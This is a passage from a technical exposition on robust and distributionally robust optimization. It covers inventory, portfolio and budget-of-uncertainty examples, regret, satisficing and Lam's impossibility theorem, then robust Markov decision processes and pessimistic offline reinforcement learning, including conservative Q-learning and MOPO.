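Capping the probability of exceeding the weight limit at 0.57 percent lowers the total value of the selection by 1.54 percent, less than a third of the loss under full protection, because independent errors mostly cancel. Even 1.54 percent overstates the loss in a sense, since the nominal selection used for comparison exceeds the weight limit about half the time.

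Weakening the protection helped much less in PILOT4, the NETLIB problem whose nominal solution failed so badly. Full protection worsened the objective value by 7.11 percent, and weaker protection worsened it almost as much unless the planner accepted a high probability of violation. Bertsimas and Sim attribute this to the small number of uncertain coefficients in each constraint. With ten such coefficients, for example, limiting the probability of violation to 1 percent requires a budget of 8.2, close to the 10 that gives full protection.

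In the third problem, the uncertainty is in the objective. An investor divides money among 150 stocks with independent returns. Expected returns rise evenly from 15 to 20 percent, and the possible deviation rises with them, from 2.4 to 29 percentage points. These are the results for several budgets:

| Budget Γ | Expected return | Lowest return in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | −8.9% |
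| 5 | 18.4% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 17.8% | 10.8% |
| 15 | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| 20 | 16.8% | 12.5% |
| 45 | 15.0% | 12.7% |

With no protection, the investor buys only the stock with the highest expected return, which is also the riskiest. A budget of 5 lowers the expected return by 1.6 points but raises the lowest simulated return by 18 points, mainly because the investor spreads the money over about 90 stocks. Raising the budget from 20 to 45 lowers the expected return by another 1.8 points, with almost no benefit. At 45, the investor holds only the safest stock, which can never return less than 12.7 percent. The portfolio for a budget of 20 could in theory return as little as 1.4 percent, but only if all 150 independent stocks had their worst result at once.

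### Protecting against regret

Robust plans can also be expensive because they protect the worst-case profit. The order of 20 units guarantees the seller 160 for any demand from 20 to 100. It is the best order if demand is 20, but it forgoes 640 if demand is 100. A seller who cares about missed profit can instead minimize the largest regret, where regret is the gap between the profit from the chosen order and the profit from the best order for the same demand.

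For an order of x, each unit of unmet demand forgoes 8 and each unsold unit wastes 2. The largest regret is therefore either 8·(100 − x), if demand is 100, or 2·(x − 20), if demand is 20. Raising x lowers one and raises the other, so the best order makes them equal:

8·(100 − x) = 2·(x − 20), which gives x = 84.

The largest regret is then 128. The seller's main options compare as follows:

| Order | Reason for choosing it | Profit if demand is 60 | Average profit over demands of 20, 60 and 100 | Lowest profit | Largest regret |
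|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Highest guaranteed profit | 160 | 160 | 160 | 640 |
| 60 | Nominal solution | 480 | 346.7 | 80 | 320 |
| 84 | Smallest worst-case regret | 432 | 378.7 | 32 | 128 |
| 100 | Highest average profit | 400 | 400 | 0 | 160 |

The order of 84 seems to cost 48 relative to the nominal optimum of 480. But its true expected profit is 32 higher than the nominal solution's and only 21.3 below the best possible 400. The order is also close to Scarf's 84.5, although the seller used only the range of demand.

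An order of 84 can earn as little as 32, so it doesn't suit a seller who would go bankrupt with a profit below 100. The choice also depends heavily on the assumed range of demand. If the seller believes that demand could reach 200, the smallest worst-case regret comes from ordering 164 units, which earns only 272 on average if demand is in fact 20, 60 or 100. The order with the highest guaranteed profit stays at 20. Regret is also harder to compute in larger models, because it depends on the best decision for every possible parameter value.

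### Choosing among equally safe plans

Some of the price of robustness brings no extra protection. Several plans may have the same worst-case value, and a solver that maximizes only this value may return any of them. Suppose the seller has 120 in cash, is certain to sell at least 54 units and can buy from either of two suppliers. One charges 2.20 per unit, and the other charges between 1.80 and 2.20. Their worst-case prices are equal, so the solver may choose the first supplier, although the second is never more expensive and usually cheaper.

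Dan Iancu and Nikolaos Trichakis proposed a remedy in 2014. They call a robust solution Pareto robustly optimal if no other plan does at least as well for every parameter value in the uncertainty set and better for some. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* explains the name by treating the problem as having infinitely many objectives, one for each possible parameter value.

For a linear program with an uncertain objective pᵀx, finding such a solution takes only one more linear program. The planner first finds the best worst-case value and keeps it as a constraint. Among the plans that achieve it, the planner then picks the one with the highest value for a single p in the interior of the uncertainty set, such as its centre. If another plan y did at least as well as the chosen plan x for every p, the difference pᵀ(y − x) would be linear in p and never negative on the set. It would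 also be zero at the interior point, because y would achieve the best worst-case value too and x has the highest value at that point among such plans. A linear function that is never negative on the set and zero at an interior point is zero everywhere, so y cannot be better for any p. In the supplier example, an interior price of 2.00 leads the seller to the second supplier.

The same waste occurs when later decisions react to the data. Suppose the seller already has 60 units, must serve all demand between 20 and 100, and can buy more units at 5 each. The cheapest linear rule for buying them guarantees a profit of 80, and so does buying only the units demanded beyond 60. But if demand is exactly 60, the linear rule earns 100 less. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) extends the concept to such two-stage problems and proves that some piecewise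 linear decision rule always satisfies it. In its numerical example on facility location, these solutions did significantly better outside the worst case than ordinary adjustable solutions. Finding them in large problems remains difficult.

Pareto robustness does not worsen the worst-case result, but it helps only if several solutions tie for the best worst-case result. The seller's robust solution of ordering 20 units is unique, so Pareto robustness cannot improve on it.

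### Setting a target

A planner may find it easier to name an acceptable profit than the size of an ambiguity set. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) describes an approach called satisficing. The planner sets a target and looks for the decision that still reaches it under the largest possible ambiguity set. Suppose the seller has observed demands of 20, 60 and 100 equally often and wants an expected profit of at least 350. With a Wasserstein set, the best decision is to order 100 units, which guarantees an expected profit of at least 350 for any radius up to 5.

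This guarantee does not cover distributions outside that radius. Daniel Long, Melvyn Sim and Minglong Zhou developed a version called robust satisficing, which limits the shortfall for every distribution. For a target τ, the planner solves

minimize k over x and k ≥ 0, subject to E_P[f(x, ξ)] ≥ τ − k·d(P, P̂) for every distribution P.

Here P̂ is the distribution of the observed data, d is a distance between distributions, and k is the largest shortfall per unit of distance. When P = P̂, the constraint requires the decision to reach the target on the observed data.

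For a target of 350 and demand limited to the range from 20 to 100, the best order is about 83 units, with k = 7.9. If demand were always 20, the Wasserstein distance from the observed distribution would be 40. An order of 100 would then earn nothing, which is 350 below the target, or 8.75 per unit of distance. An order of 83 would earn about 33. On the observed data, the average profit is 377.8 for an order of 83 and 400 for an order of 100, so the seller gives up about 22 in average profit to fall less far below the target if the data are badly misleading.

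The target now determines the amount of protection. A target of 400 leaves no room for protection, so the planner orders 100. The optimal value from sample average approximation (SAA) is too high on average, so a planner who sets the target as a share of that value may demand more than any decision can deliver.

Tsang and Shehadeh propose a mixture instead. They maximize

(1 − θ) · (sample average) + θ · (worst-case expected value),

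with θ between 0 and 1. If the ambiguity set contains every distribution on the range from 20 to 100, the seller orders 100 units for θ below 0.4, 60 units for θ between 0.4 and 0.7, and 20 units above that. They prove that, under mild conditions, some θ makes the model's optimal value an unbiased estimate of the true optimum, because the SAA value is too high on average and the DRO value is typically too low. The planner doesn't know this θ, however, and an unbiased forecast does not imply a better decision. An earlier study by Shehadeh and Tucker applied a similar mixture to disaster relief. Its plans were less conservative than those from DRO and performed better after a disaster than those from SAA.

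### Choosing the amount of protection

The most common way to choose the amount of protection in machine learning is cross-validation. The planner computes plans for several amounts, evaluates each plan on held-out data and keeps the amount with the highest average value.

Gotoh and colleagues argue that the average alone is a poor guide, because it ignores the main benefit of protection. They study a form of DRO in which a parameter δ controls the amount of protection and δ = 0 is SAA. For small δ, it maximizes approximately

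average reward − c·δ·(variance of the reward),

where the constant c depends on the divergence that measures how far a distribution is from the data. At the SAA solution, the average reward is at its maximum and therefore flat, so moving the decision by an amount proportional to δ costs only about δ². The variance is usually not flat there, and it falls in proportion to δ. A little protection thus reduces the variance a great deal at almost no cost to the average.

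They recommend plotting average reward against variance for a range of values of δ and choosing a point on this frontier. The true frontier is unknown, so they estimate it with the bootstrap:

1. Draw n observations at random, with replacement, from the n available.
2. Solve the robust problem on this sample for each δ.
3. Compute the mean and variance of each solution's reward on the original data.
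4. Repeat many times and average the results for each δ, adding to the variance the spread of the means between samples.

In one of their examples, an investor chooses among ten industry portfolios with only 50 months of data. Average utility is highest at δ = 0, so choosing δ by the average alone would give no protection. But δ = 3 reduces the estimated variance by 42 percent and expected utility by only 0.07 percent. They consider δ between 2 and 5 reasonable. Ambiguity sets sized to contain the true distribution with the usual 90, 95 or 99 percent confidence give portfolios at the conservative end of the frontier. In a medical classification problem with 569 patients, δ = 0.2 even improves the average by 1.1 percent while cutting the variance by 33 percent. They show that such gains in the average are small, can't be guaranteed and disappear as the sample grows.

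These are bootstrap estimates. The theory assumes a smooth, strictly concave reward, but the seller's expected profit has a kink at 100 units, so even a little protection lowers it noticeably. Ordering 90 units instead lowers the average by 3.3 percent and the variance by 23 percent, which may still be a good trade.

### A limit on improving the true value

These results leave open whether protection can systematically raise the true expected value. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) proves that it generally cannot in large samples. The theorem covers any method that adds protection to SAA through a parameter λ that shrinks to zero as the number of observations n grows, including penalties, divergence DRO and Wasserstein DRO.

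Let x* be the truly best decision. If the problem is smooth, the computed decision x̂ satisfies

x̂ − x* ≈ Y/√n + λK,

where Y is a normal random vector with mean zero that represents sampling error, and K is the direction in which protection moves the decision. Near the optimum, the loss is half the squared distance from x*, weighted by the curvature H of the expected objective. The optimality gap is therefore about

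YᵀHY/(2n) + λ²·KᵀHK/2 + λ·KᵀHY/√n.

The term YᵀHY/(2n) is the gap of SAA. The term with λ² is a loss that protection always adds. The last term can be positive or negative, but its mean is zero for any given size of the SAA gap, because Y and −Y are equally likely, so it adds only noise. If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, both added terms become negligible and the two methods perform alike. If it shrinks more slowly, the λ² term dominates and the protected decision is clearly worse.

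Protection can increase the average loss because it moves an order in the same direction whether or not sampling error has already made the order too low. Suppose sampling error makes an order 10 units too high or too low with equal probability, and the loss is the square of the error. The average loss is 100. If the planner always orders 5 units less for safety, the order is either 5 units too high or 15 too low, and the average loss rises to 125.

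Lam extends the comparison beyond the average optimality gap to any penalty that rises with the gap at a constant or increasing rate. The expected penalty is at least as high with protection as without it, apart from differences negligible in large samples. This is consistent with the well-known statistical result that a suitable ridge penalty always improves the average accuracy of a regression. Lam explains that this improvement is only of order 1/n², whereas the gap itself is of order 1/n. In any single sample, random differences of order 1/n^1.5 between the two solutions hide the improvement.

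The portfolio formulas show how much this depends on the sample size. With N assets, T months and a best possible Sharpe ratio of S, investing the best constant fraction of the computed amounts recovers the following share of the value lost to estimation error:

(N/T) / (S² + N/T).

With 25 assets and S = 0.20, this is 84 percent after ten years and 34 percent after a hundred, and it goes to zero as the data accumulate. The investor also has to know S well enough to choose the right fraction.

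Lam disagrees with Gotoh and colleagues more about what to measure than about the mathematics. Lam argues that the objective should already include any aversion to risk, and that random variation in outcomes averages out when a planner uses the same decision many times. Gotoh and colleagues value low variance because a decision with widely spread rewards is more sensitive to errors in the model. Lam accepts that in high-stakes cases a planner may want a reliable bound on performance, which DRO can provide even if it doesn't improve the decision.

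### When protection does raise the true value

The theorem requires a sample that is large relative to the number of decisions, and in small samples protection can help. The seller who knows only the range of demand and places the regret-based order of 84 units earns 378.7 on average. A seller who uses SAA earns less than this with one observed demand (302.2) or two (355.6), but more with four (387.2). The comparison slightly favours the regret-based order because the SAA seller doesn't know the range. Lam mentions methods for inventory problems that do better than SAA for every sample size and every value of the unknown parameter, if the planner knows the general form of the demand distribution.

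Similar conditions arise when a problem has many decision variables but few data. If only a few of the variables matter, a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero can improve the result considerably. Some forms of Wasserstein DRO are equivalent to such penalties, so they can bring the same benefit.

Non-smooth problems are another exception. The optimality gap of SAA may then shrink only as 1/√n, whereas John Duchi and Hongseok Namkoong showed in 2019 that the gap of DRO with a chi-square divergence shrinks as 1/n in certain examples. A planner who solves many similar problems at once, such as ordering thousands of products with a few sales records each, can also gain by pulling each solution toward a pooled estimate. This is the shrinkage that Smith and Winkler recommend, applied to decisions.

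Lam's theorem also assumes that the constraints are known and that the data are independent draws from the distribution that will apply in future. It therefore does not justify dropping the safety margin from a constraint with estimated coefficients, which the nominal solution may violate half the time however good the estimates are. If the distribution has changed since the planner collected the data, SAA converges to the best decision for the old distribution. Protection may then raise the true value even with a very large sample, but only if it moves the decision in the right direction.

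## Reinforcement learning with uncertain dynamics

Unlike the seller in the ordering problem, who decides once, a robot or a warehouse manager acts repeatedly, and each action affects what is possible later, so an error in the model can do damage at every step. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such problems. A program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. It often learns in a simulation, which never matches the real environment exactly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* that what the agent learns in an idealized environment can fail catastrophically when the environment changes slightly.

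### Markov decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has states s, actions a, a reward r(s, a), and transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, possibly at random. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is less than 1, so roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps matter most.

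Let V(s) be the highest expected total reward from state s onward. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′|s, a)·V(s′) }.

Value iteration solves this equation by starting from any guess for V, computing the right-hand side for every state, and using the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below 1 percent of its initial size within 44 rounds.

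In practice, transition probabilities are usually estimates. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) note in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that these estimates are often far from accurate and that optimal policies may be very sensitive to them.

### The robust Bellman equation

J. K. Satia and Roy Lave studied uncertain transition probabilities as early as 1973. The modern theory comes from Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and from Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. They replace each estimated distribution with an ambiguity set 𝒫(s, a) and let an imagined opponent choose the worst member:

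V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′)·V(s′) }.

Suppose a drone has to fly ten legs to deliver a parcel. A delivery earns 100, a crash on any leg earns nothing, and there is no discounting. On each leg, the drone can fly fast or carefully. Careful flying succeeds with probability 0.985, which the operator knows from long experience. Fast flying has an estimated success rate of 0.99, but the true rate may be as low as 0.97.

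With one leg left, the nominal value is 99 for flying fast and 98.5 for flying carefully, so the nominal policy is to fly fast. One step of robust value iteration gives 97 for fast and 98.5 for careful, so the robust policy is to fly carefully. With two legs left, the robust values are 0.97 · 98.5 = 95.5 for flying the next leg fast and 0.985 · 98.5 = 97.0 for flying it carefully, so careful is again better. After ten steps, the robust policy is to fly carefully on every leg, with a guaranteed value of 86.0. The nominal policy is still to fly fast on every leg, with a predicted value of 90.4.

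Iyengar suggests taking the ambiguity set from a statistical confidence region, as in the ordering problem with 24 records. With two possible outcomes and n recorded attempts, the radius for 95 percent confidence is 3.84/(2n). A lower limit of 0.97 corresponds to about 146 attempts at fast flying. If the observed success rate stayed at 0.99, the robust policy would switch to fast flying after about 1,750 attempts, when the lower limit passes 0.985.

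Robustness adds little computation. The same duality that simplifies other robust problems reduces finding the worst distribution for one action to a search over a single number. Nilim and El Ghaoui report that their robust algorithm has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary Bellman recursion.

### Choosing the worst transition separately at each state

The robust equation depends on an assumption called rectangularity: the opponent's choice in one state doesn't limit its choices in any other. The proof needs this at one point. Let p be the distribution for the current step and P′ the distributions for all later steps. Then

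min over (p, P′) of E_p[ r + γ·(value under P′) ] = min over p of E_p[ r + γ·min over P′ of (value under P′) ].

The two sides are equal only if the opponent can combine any p with any P′. Iyengar objected that Nilim and El Ghaoui, in an early report, gave the robust equation without recognizing that it requires this assumption.

Rectangularity makes the problem tractable but can make it very pessimistic. If the drone always flies fast, it delivers the parcel with probability 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 under the estimates. In the worst case, the success rate is 0.97 on every leg, and the probability of delivery falls to 0.97¹⁰ = 0.737. Suppose the operator has separate records for each leg, and each true rate has an independent 2.5 percent chance of being as low as 0.97. The probability that all ten are that low is about 1 in 10¹⁶, and the probability that three or more are is about 1 in 600. If each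 estimate is also right on average, the average probability of delivery is still 0.904, because the expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations.

The figure of 0.737 is much more plausible if the errors have a common cause, as with the truck and the faulty scale. A single mistake is enough to produce it if a weak battery lowers the success rate on every leg, or if the operator has used one estimate for all ten.

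A common cause can also make the rectangular worst case impossible. Suppose five legs go east and five go west, and an unknown wind lowers the success rate of each leg to 0.98 in one direction and raises it to 1 in the other. Whichever way the wind blows, the drone succeeds with probability 0.98⁵ = 0.904. A rectangular set allows a headwind in both directions, so its worst-case success probability is 0.98¹⁰ = 0.817.

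### Less powerful opponents

Iyengar's opponent chooses separately for every combination of state and action, a condition called (s,a)-rectangularity. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, studied a weaker condition, s-rectangularity. The opponent still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) explains that the opponent can react to the agent's action under (s,a)-rectangularity, but must commit before seeing it under s-rectangularity.

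An example from Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows how much this matters. In every second period, the agent chooses between two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 in the next period and the other to nothing, and then the agent returns to the doors. With γ = 0.9, an agent who knew the right door would earn 4.74. The best guarantee for an agent who doesn't know it depends on the opponent:

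| What the opponent may do | Best guaranteed value |
|---|---|
| Place the reward after seeing which door the agent chose | 0 |
| Place the reward anew each time, before the agent chooses | 2.37 |
| Place the reward once, behind the same door for good | 4.29 |

Every choice fails against the first opponent, but the agent can find the reward half the time against the second by tossing a coin. Randomizing therefore helps under s-rectangularity, whereas a deterministic policy is always good enough under (s,a)-rectangularity. Grand-Clément points out that randomized policies can be hard to justify to practitioners, for example when the actions are medical treatments.

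Against the third opponent, the agent tosses a coin once, sees the result and picks the right door from then on. The best policy now depends on the past, so no rule based only on the current state can match it. This opponent is often the most realistic, since many transition probabilities are unknown but fixed. Iyengar proves that a policy that always acts the same way in the same state has the same value against a fixed opponent as against a changing one. The difference between the opponents does matter for policies that learn, but the robust Bellman equation doesn't account for the benefit of learning.

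### What happens without rectangularity

If a planner considers only the combinations of transition probabilities that can occur together, even computing the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that approximating it is also NP-hard.

Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues that reduces a well-known NP-hard problem to this one. The states are points on a map, the agent has no choices, and it earns 1 whenever it is at its starting point. The opponent chooses the probabilities of moving along each road, but the probabilities of arriving at each point must add up to 1, just as the probabilities of leaving it do. This links the states, because a higher probability of reaching a point from one neighbour leaves less for the others. The opponent wants to keep the agent away from the starting point for as long as possible,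 and the best it could do is a tour that visits every other point exactly once before returning. Computing the worst case therefore reveals whether such a tour exists, which is the NP-hard problem.

R-rectangular sets avoid part of this difficulty. In these sets, a few factors drive all the transitions, and the opponent chooses separately for each factor instead of each state. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* lists them among the sets for which dynamic programming can compute the worst case efficiently. They suit problems such as the drone in the wind, where one cause affects many states.

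Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu proposed another kind of set, called "lightning does not strike twice", which limits how many states may deviate from their estimates. It is the sequential counterpart of the budget of uncertainty. If at most two of the drone's legs can have a success rate of 0.97, flying fast everywhere guarantees 86.8, compared with 86.0 for flying carefully. Such budgets are easy to handle in this chain but not in general. When only rewards are uncertain, a planner can compute the best randomized policy efficiently, but finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with two periods and a single final reward that may deviate.

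Grand-Clément (2024) shows in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that if dynamic programming solves a non-rectangular model, some rectangular set gives the same results. To rule out more combinations than any rectangular set can, a planner must therefore give up the robust Bellman equation and its speed.

### The price in data

Protection could also require more data. Shi and colleagues studied how many samples an agent needs to learn a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best possible worst-case value. They assume (s,a)-rectangularity and a simulator that can produce samples for any state and action. With S states and A actions, ordinary reinforcement learning needs about

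SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples to come within ε of its own optimum, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

The answer for robust learning depends on how the planner measures the distance between distributions. The total variation distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a set of radius σ, robust learning needs about

SA / ((1 − γ)² · max(1 − γ, σ) · ε²)

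samples. This is never more than ordinary learning needs. With γ = 0.99, the number is the same for radii up to 0.01 and ten times smaller for a radius of 0.1. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better.

Robust learning can be easier because the opponent reduces the differences in value between states, so a mistake about which state comes next does less harm. With a radius of 0.1, the opponent can move a tenth of the probability to the worst state at every step, so a good position rarely lasts long. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the values of two states can differ by up to 100 in an ordinary problem but only by about 10 in the robust one.

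With the chi-square divergence, robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. For a radius of 1, it needs about SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples, which is 100 times as many as ordinary learning if γ = 0.99. When the radius is large, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to it.

Rare events help explain this. If an accident has an estimated probability q, its worst-case probability in a chi-square set of radius σ is q + √(σq(1 − q)). For σ = 1 and an estimate of 1 in 10,000, that is about 1 percent. If the true probability is 4 in 10,000, the worst case should be about 2 percent. The agent therefore has to estimate tiny probabilities very precisely. A total variation set would instead add the same amount to both probabilities.

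These results compare the number of samples needed to reach two different targets, the best worst-case value and the best nominal value. An agent that needs fewer samples under total variation gets close to the best worst-case value, but its policy may earn much less than the best nominal policy if the estimates are right. With unlimited data, the number of samples needed would no longer matter, but this loss of reward would remain if the ambiguity set stayed the same size, for instance because the simulator differs from reality.

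### The price in reward

The drone shows both sides of this price. The table gives the expected reward of each policy when some legs have a success rate of 0.97 for fast flying and the others have the estimated 0.99:

| Legs with a success rate of 0.97 | Nominal policy (fast) | Robust policy (careful) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| 1 | 88.6 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 86.8 | 86.0 |
| 3 | 85.1 | 86.0 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 86.0 |
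| 10 | 73.7 | 86.0 |

If the model is right, the robust policy earns about 5 percent less than the nominal one. If the model is wrong on every leg, the robust policy earns about 17 percent more. It earns more only if at least three legs are bad, which has a probability of about 1 in 600 when the errors are independent as described earlier. If a common cause makes either all legs bad or none, the robust policy has the higher average reward only when the probability of that cause exceeds 27 percent. An operator who would accept a slightly lower average to avoid a success rate of 74 percent may still prefer the robust policy.

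Robust training doesn't always reduce a learned policy's performance under the nominal model. In 2017, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues trained simulated robots to move while a second learning program applied forces to destabilize them. They reported that the resulting policies coped better with changes between training and testing, such as different masses or friction. In these tests, the policies also outperformed conventionally trained ones when nothing disturbed the robots.

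A robust policy can't outperform the best nominal policy when the nominal model is exactly right. The ordinary training must therefore have failed to find the best policy, and the disturbances probably helped the agent find better ones. The experiment measures the combined effect of protection and a different way of training. It also covers only simulated robots, and its opponent applied physical forces instead of choosing from a set of transition probabilities with a known radius. It supports training against disturbances in such tasks but doesn't show that a robust Bellman equation would protect a policy without reducing its performance under the nominal model.

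## Pessimism when learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning uses existing records to learn a policy without any new trials. A hospital, for example, can't experiment on patients as freely as an agent can try actions in a simulator, but it has records of past treatments. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, give health records and recordings of human driving as examples of suitable data.

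Without new trials, the agent can't find out which of its estimates are wrong. An agent that can run trials soon tries an action it overestimates, sees a disappointing result and lowers the estimate. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that an offline agent can't correct itself this way. It keeps the overestimate and builds its policy on it.

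### How an overestimate spreads

Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Many methods estimate Q by going through the recorded transitions from s to s′ and repeatedly applying the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The action a is in the data, but the maximum is over every action a′, including those the data never show in state s′. The maximum tends to pick an action whose value is overestimated, which is the optimizer's curse, and the update then carries the error into the value of the earlier state.

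Suppose a task has ten steps and no discounting. Each step offers three actions that earn nothing and lead to the same next state. The estimate of each action's value has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. As in Smith and Winkler's example with three worthless options, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The agent therefore overestimates the last step by 0.85 on average, the last two by 1.7 and the whole task by 8.5.

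With neural networks, the error can grow without limit, because the network's inflated estimates become the targets for its next update. Kumar and colleagues trained an agent on recorded movements of a simulated one-legged robot. The agent used the lower of two networks' estimates, a standard precaution against overestimation, but still overestimated the value of its policy by 26 trillion. Using the lowest of 20 estimates still left an error of 885,000.

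### Judging actions by a lower bound

A pessimistic agent values each action by a low plausible estimate instead of the central one. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1 with average μ̂ and true mean μ, Hoeffding's inequality states that

P(μ̂ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for t gives a lower bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

μ̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

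The lower-confidence-bound rule picks the action for which this number is highest. With δ = 5 percent, two actions might compare as follows:

| Action | Trials | Average reward | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| B | 2 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

A greedy agent, which compares average rewards, picks B, and a pessimistic agent picks A. Two trials are too few to show which action is better. If each reward is either 0 or 1 and every success rate for B was equally likely beforehand, B's expected success rate after two successes is 0.75, so B is the better choice. But if there are 50 actions like B, each with a true success rate of 0.3 and two trials, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one has succeeded twice. The greedy agent then picks an action with an expected reward of 0.3 instead of 0.6. Shrinking the estimates toward a prior would handle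 both cases, but only if the agent knew the prior.

### A guarantee that depends on coverage

Jin and colleagues extended the rule to problems with many steps. Their pessimistic value iteration starts at the last step and works backward, computing

Q̂ₕ(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γₕ(s, a).

The margin Γₕ must be large enough to cover, with a chosen probability, the estimation error for all states, actions and steps simultaneously. It plays the same role as the opponent in the robust Bellman equation. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this pessimism with the usual strategy for agents that can explore, which add a margin to uncertain actions so they try them more often.

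If the margins hold, the learned policy loses at most

2 · Σₕ E[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)]

compared with the best policy, where the expectation is over the states and actions that the best policy would visit. The margins of all other actions drop out. If the margin is 1 point on each of the ten legs of the drone's best flight, the learned policy is at most 20 points worse than the best one, however little the records contain about other ways of flying.

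Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give a short proof for a single decision. Let b be an action's margin, k the chosen action and m the best one. Then

μₘ − μₖ ≤ μₘ − (μ̂ₖ − bₖ) ≤ μₘ − (μ̂ₘ − bₘ) ≤ 2bₘ.

The first step holds because k is worth at least its lower bound, the second because k has the highest lower bound, and the third because the estimate for m is at most bₘ too low. For a greedy agent, the corresponding limit is bₘ + bₖ, which can be very large because a greedy agent tends to choose actions with few trials.

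The guarantee therefore depends on coverage, which is how well the data represent the states and actions a policy would encounter. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that, without pessimism, the standard guarantees require good coverage of every policy under consideration. With pessimism, the agent can compete with any single policy that the data cover well. The guarantee is weak if the data cover only poor policies.

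### Other rules with the same worst case

This guarantee doesn't show that other rules are worse. Xiao and colleagues studied rules that choose the action with the highest value of

μ̂ᵢ + α/√nᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of trials of action i. The rule is pessimistic if α is negative, greedy if it is zero and optimistic if it is positive. For every α up to the usual width of a confidence interval in either direction, they proved that the largest possible expected loss is about 1/√(smallest nᵢ), apart from constants and logarithmic factors. No rule can improve on this order of magnitude. The worst case depends on the action with the fewest trials, which may be excellent or poor, and every rule is wrong in one of these cases.

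They also proved that for any rule, there are problems in which another rule with the same worst-case standing loses far less. The pessimistic rule does well when the data contain many trials of at least one good action. The optimistic rule does well when they contain many trials of all the bad actions, because an untested action is then probably a good one.

The condition for optimism is harder to meet. Suppose five of ten actions, chosen at random, have been tried very many times and the other five once each. The pessimistic rule has a smaller upper bound on its loss than the optimistic rule unless the five well-tested actions are exactly the five worst, which has a probability of 1 in 252. With only two actions, each rule has the smaller bound half the time. These results compare upper bounds, but in the paper's simulations of actual losses, the pessimistic rule was also the best in a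 growing share of problems as the number of actions increased.

Xiao and colleagues defend pessimism by proposing to judge a rule's loss relative to how hard it is to estimate the value of the best action. By this standard, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be worse by any factor. The standard favours pessimism by design, since it requires a small loss exactly when the data cover the best action well. Whether the standard is appropriate depends on where the data come from. Doctors and drivers usually choose actions they have reason to think are good, so their records probably cover the best action well more often than records of random behaviour do.

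### The first practical methods

Neural networks don't come with reliable margins for every state and action. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids computing them. It trains the network to minimize

α · E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over recorded actions ] + ½ · E[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ].

The last term is the ordinary training error, whose target is the right-hand side of the update for Q. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimizing it lowers the highest estimates, while the subtracted average raises the estimates for recorded actions.

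In a simple case with a separate estimate for each action, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α · (π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1).

Here π_β is the share of records in state s that contain action a, and π is the probability that a policy proportional to exp Q would choose it. If the policy chooses an action 30 percent of the time but only 10 percent of the records contain it, the action's estimated value falls by 2α. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is a lower bound on its true value. In the test with the one-legged robot, the estimate was 7 too low.

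D4RL is a collection of datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert about 100. On a mixture of random and expert movements by a two-legged robot, conservative Q-learning scored 91, while the best earlier method scored 3. On data from a single mediocre policy for the same robot, it scored 79, slightly below the 81 of an earlier method. In one task with a robotic hand, the better of its two versions scored 40, while imitating the recorded actions scored 57.

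*MOPO* (2020) introduced a model-based method, which learns to predict the environment:

1. Train several networks on the records to predict the next state and reward.
2. Start from recorded states and let the networks generate short imagined sequences.
3. Replace each imagined reward r with r − λ·u(s, a), where u measures the uncertainty of the prediction.
4. Train the policy on the imagined sequences.

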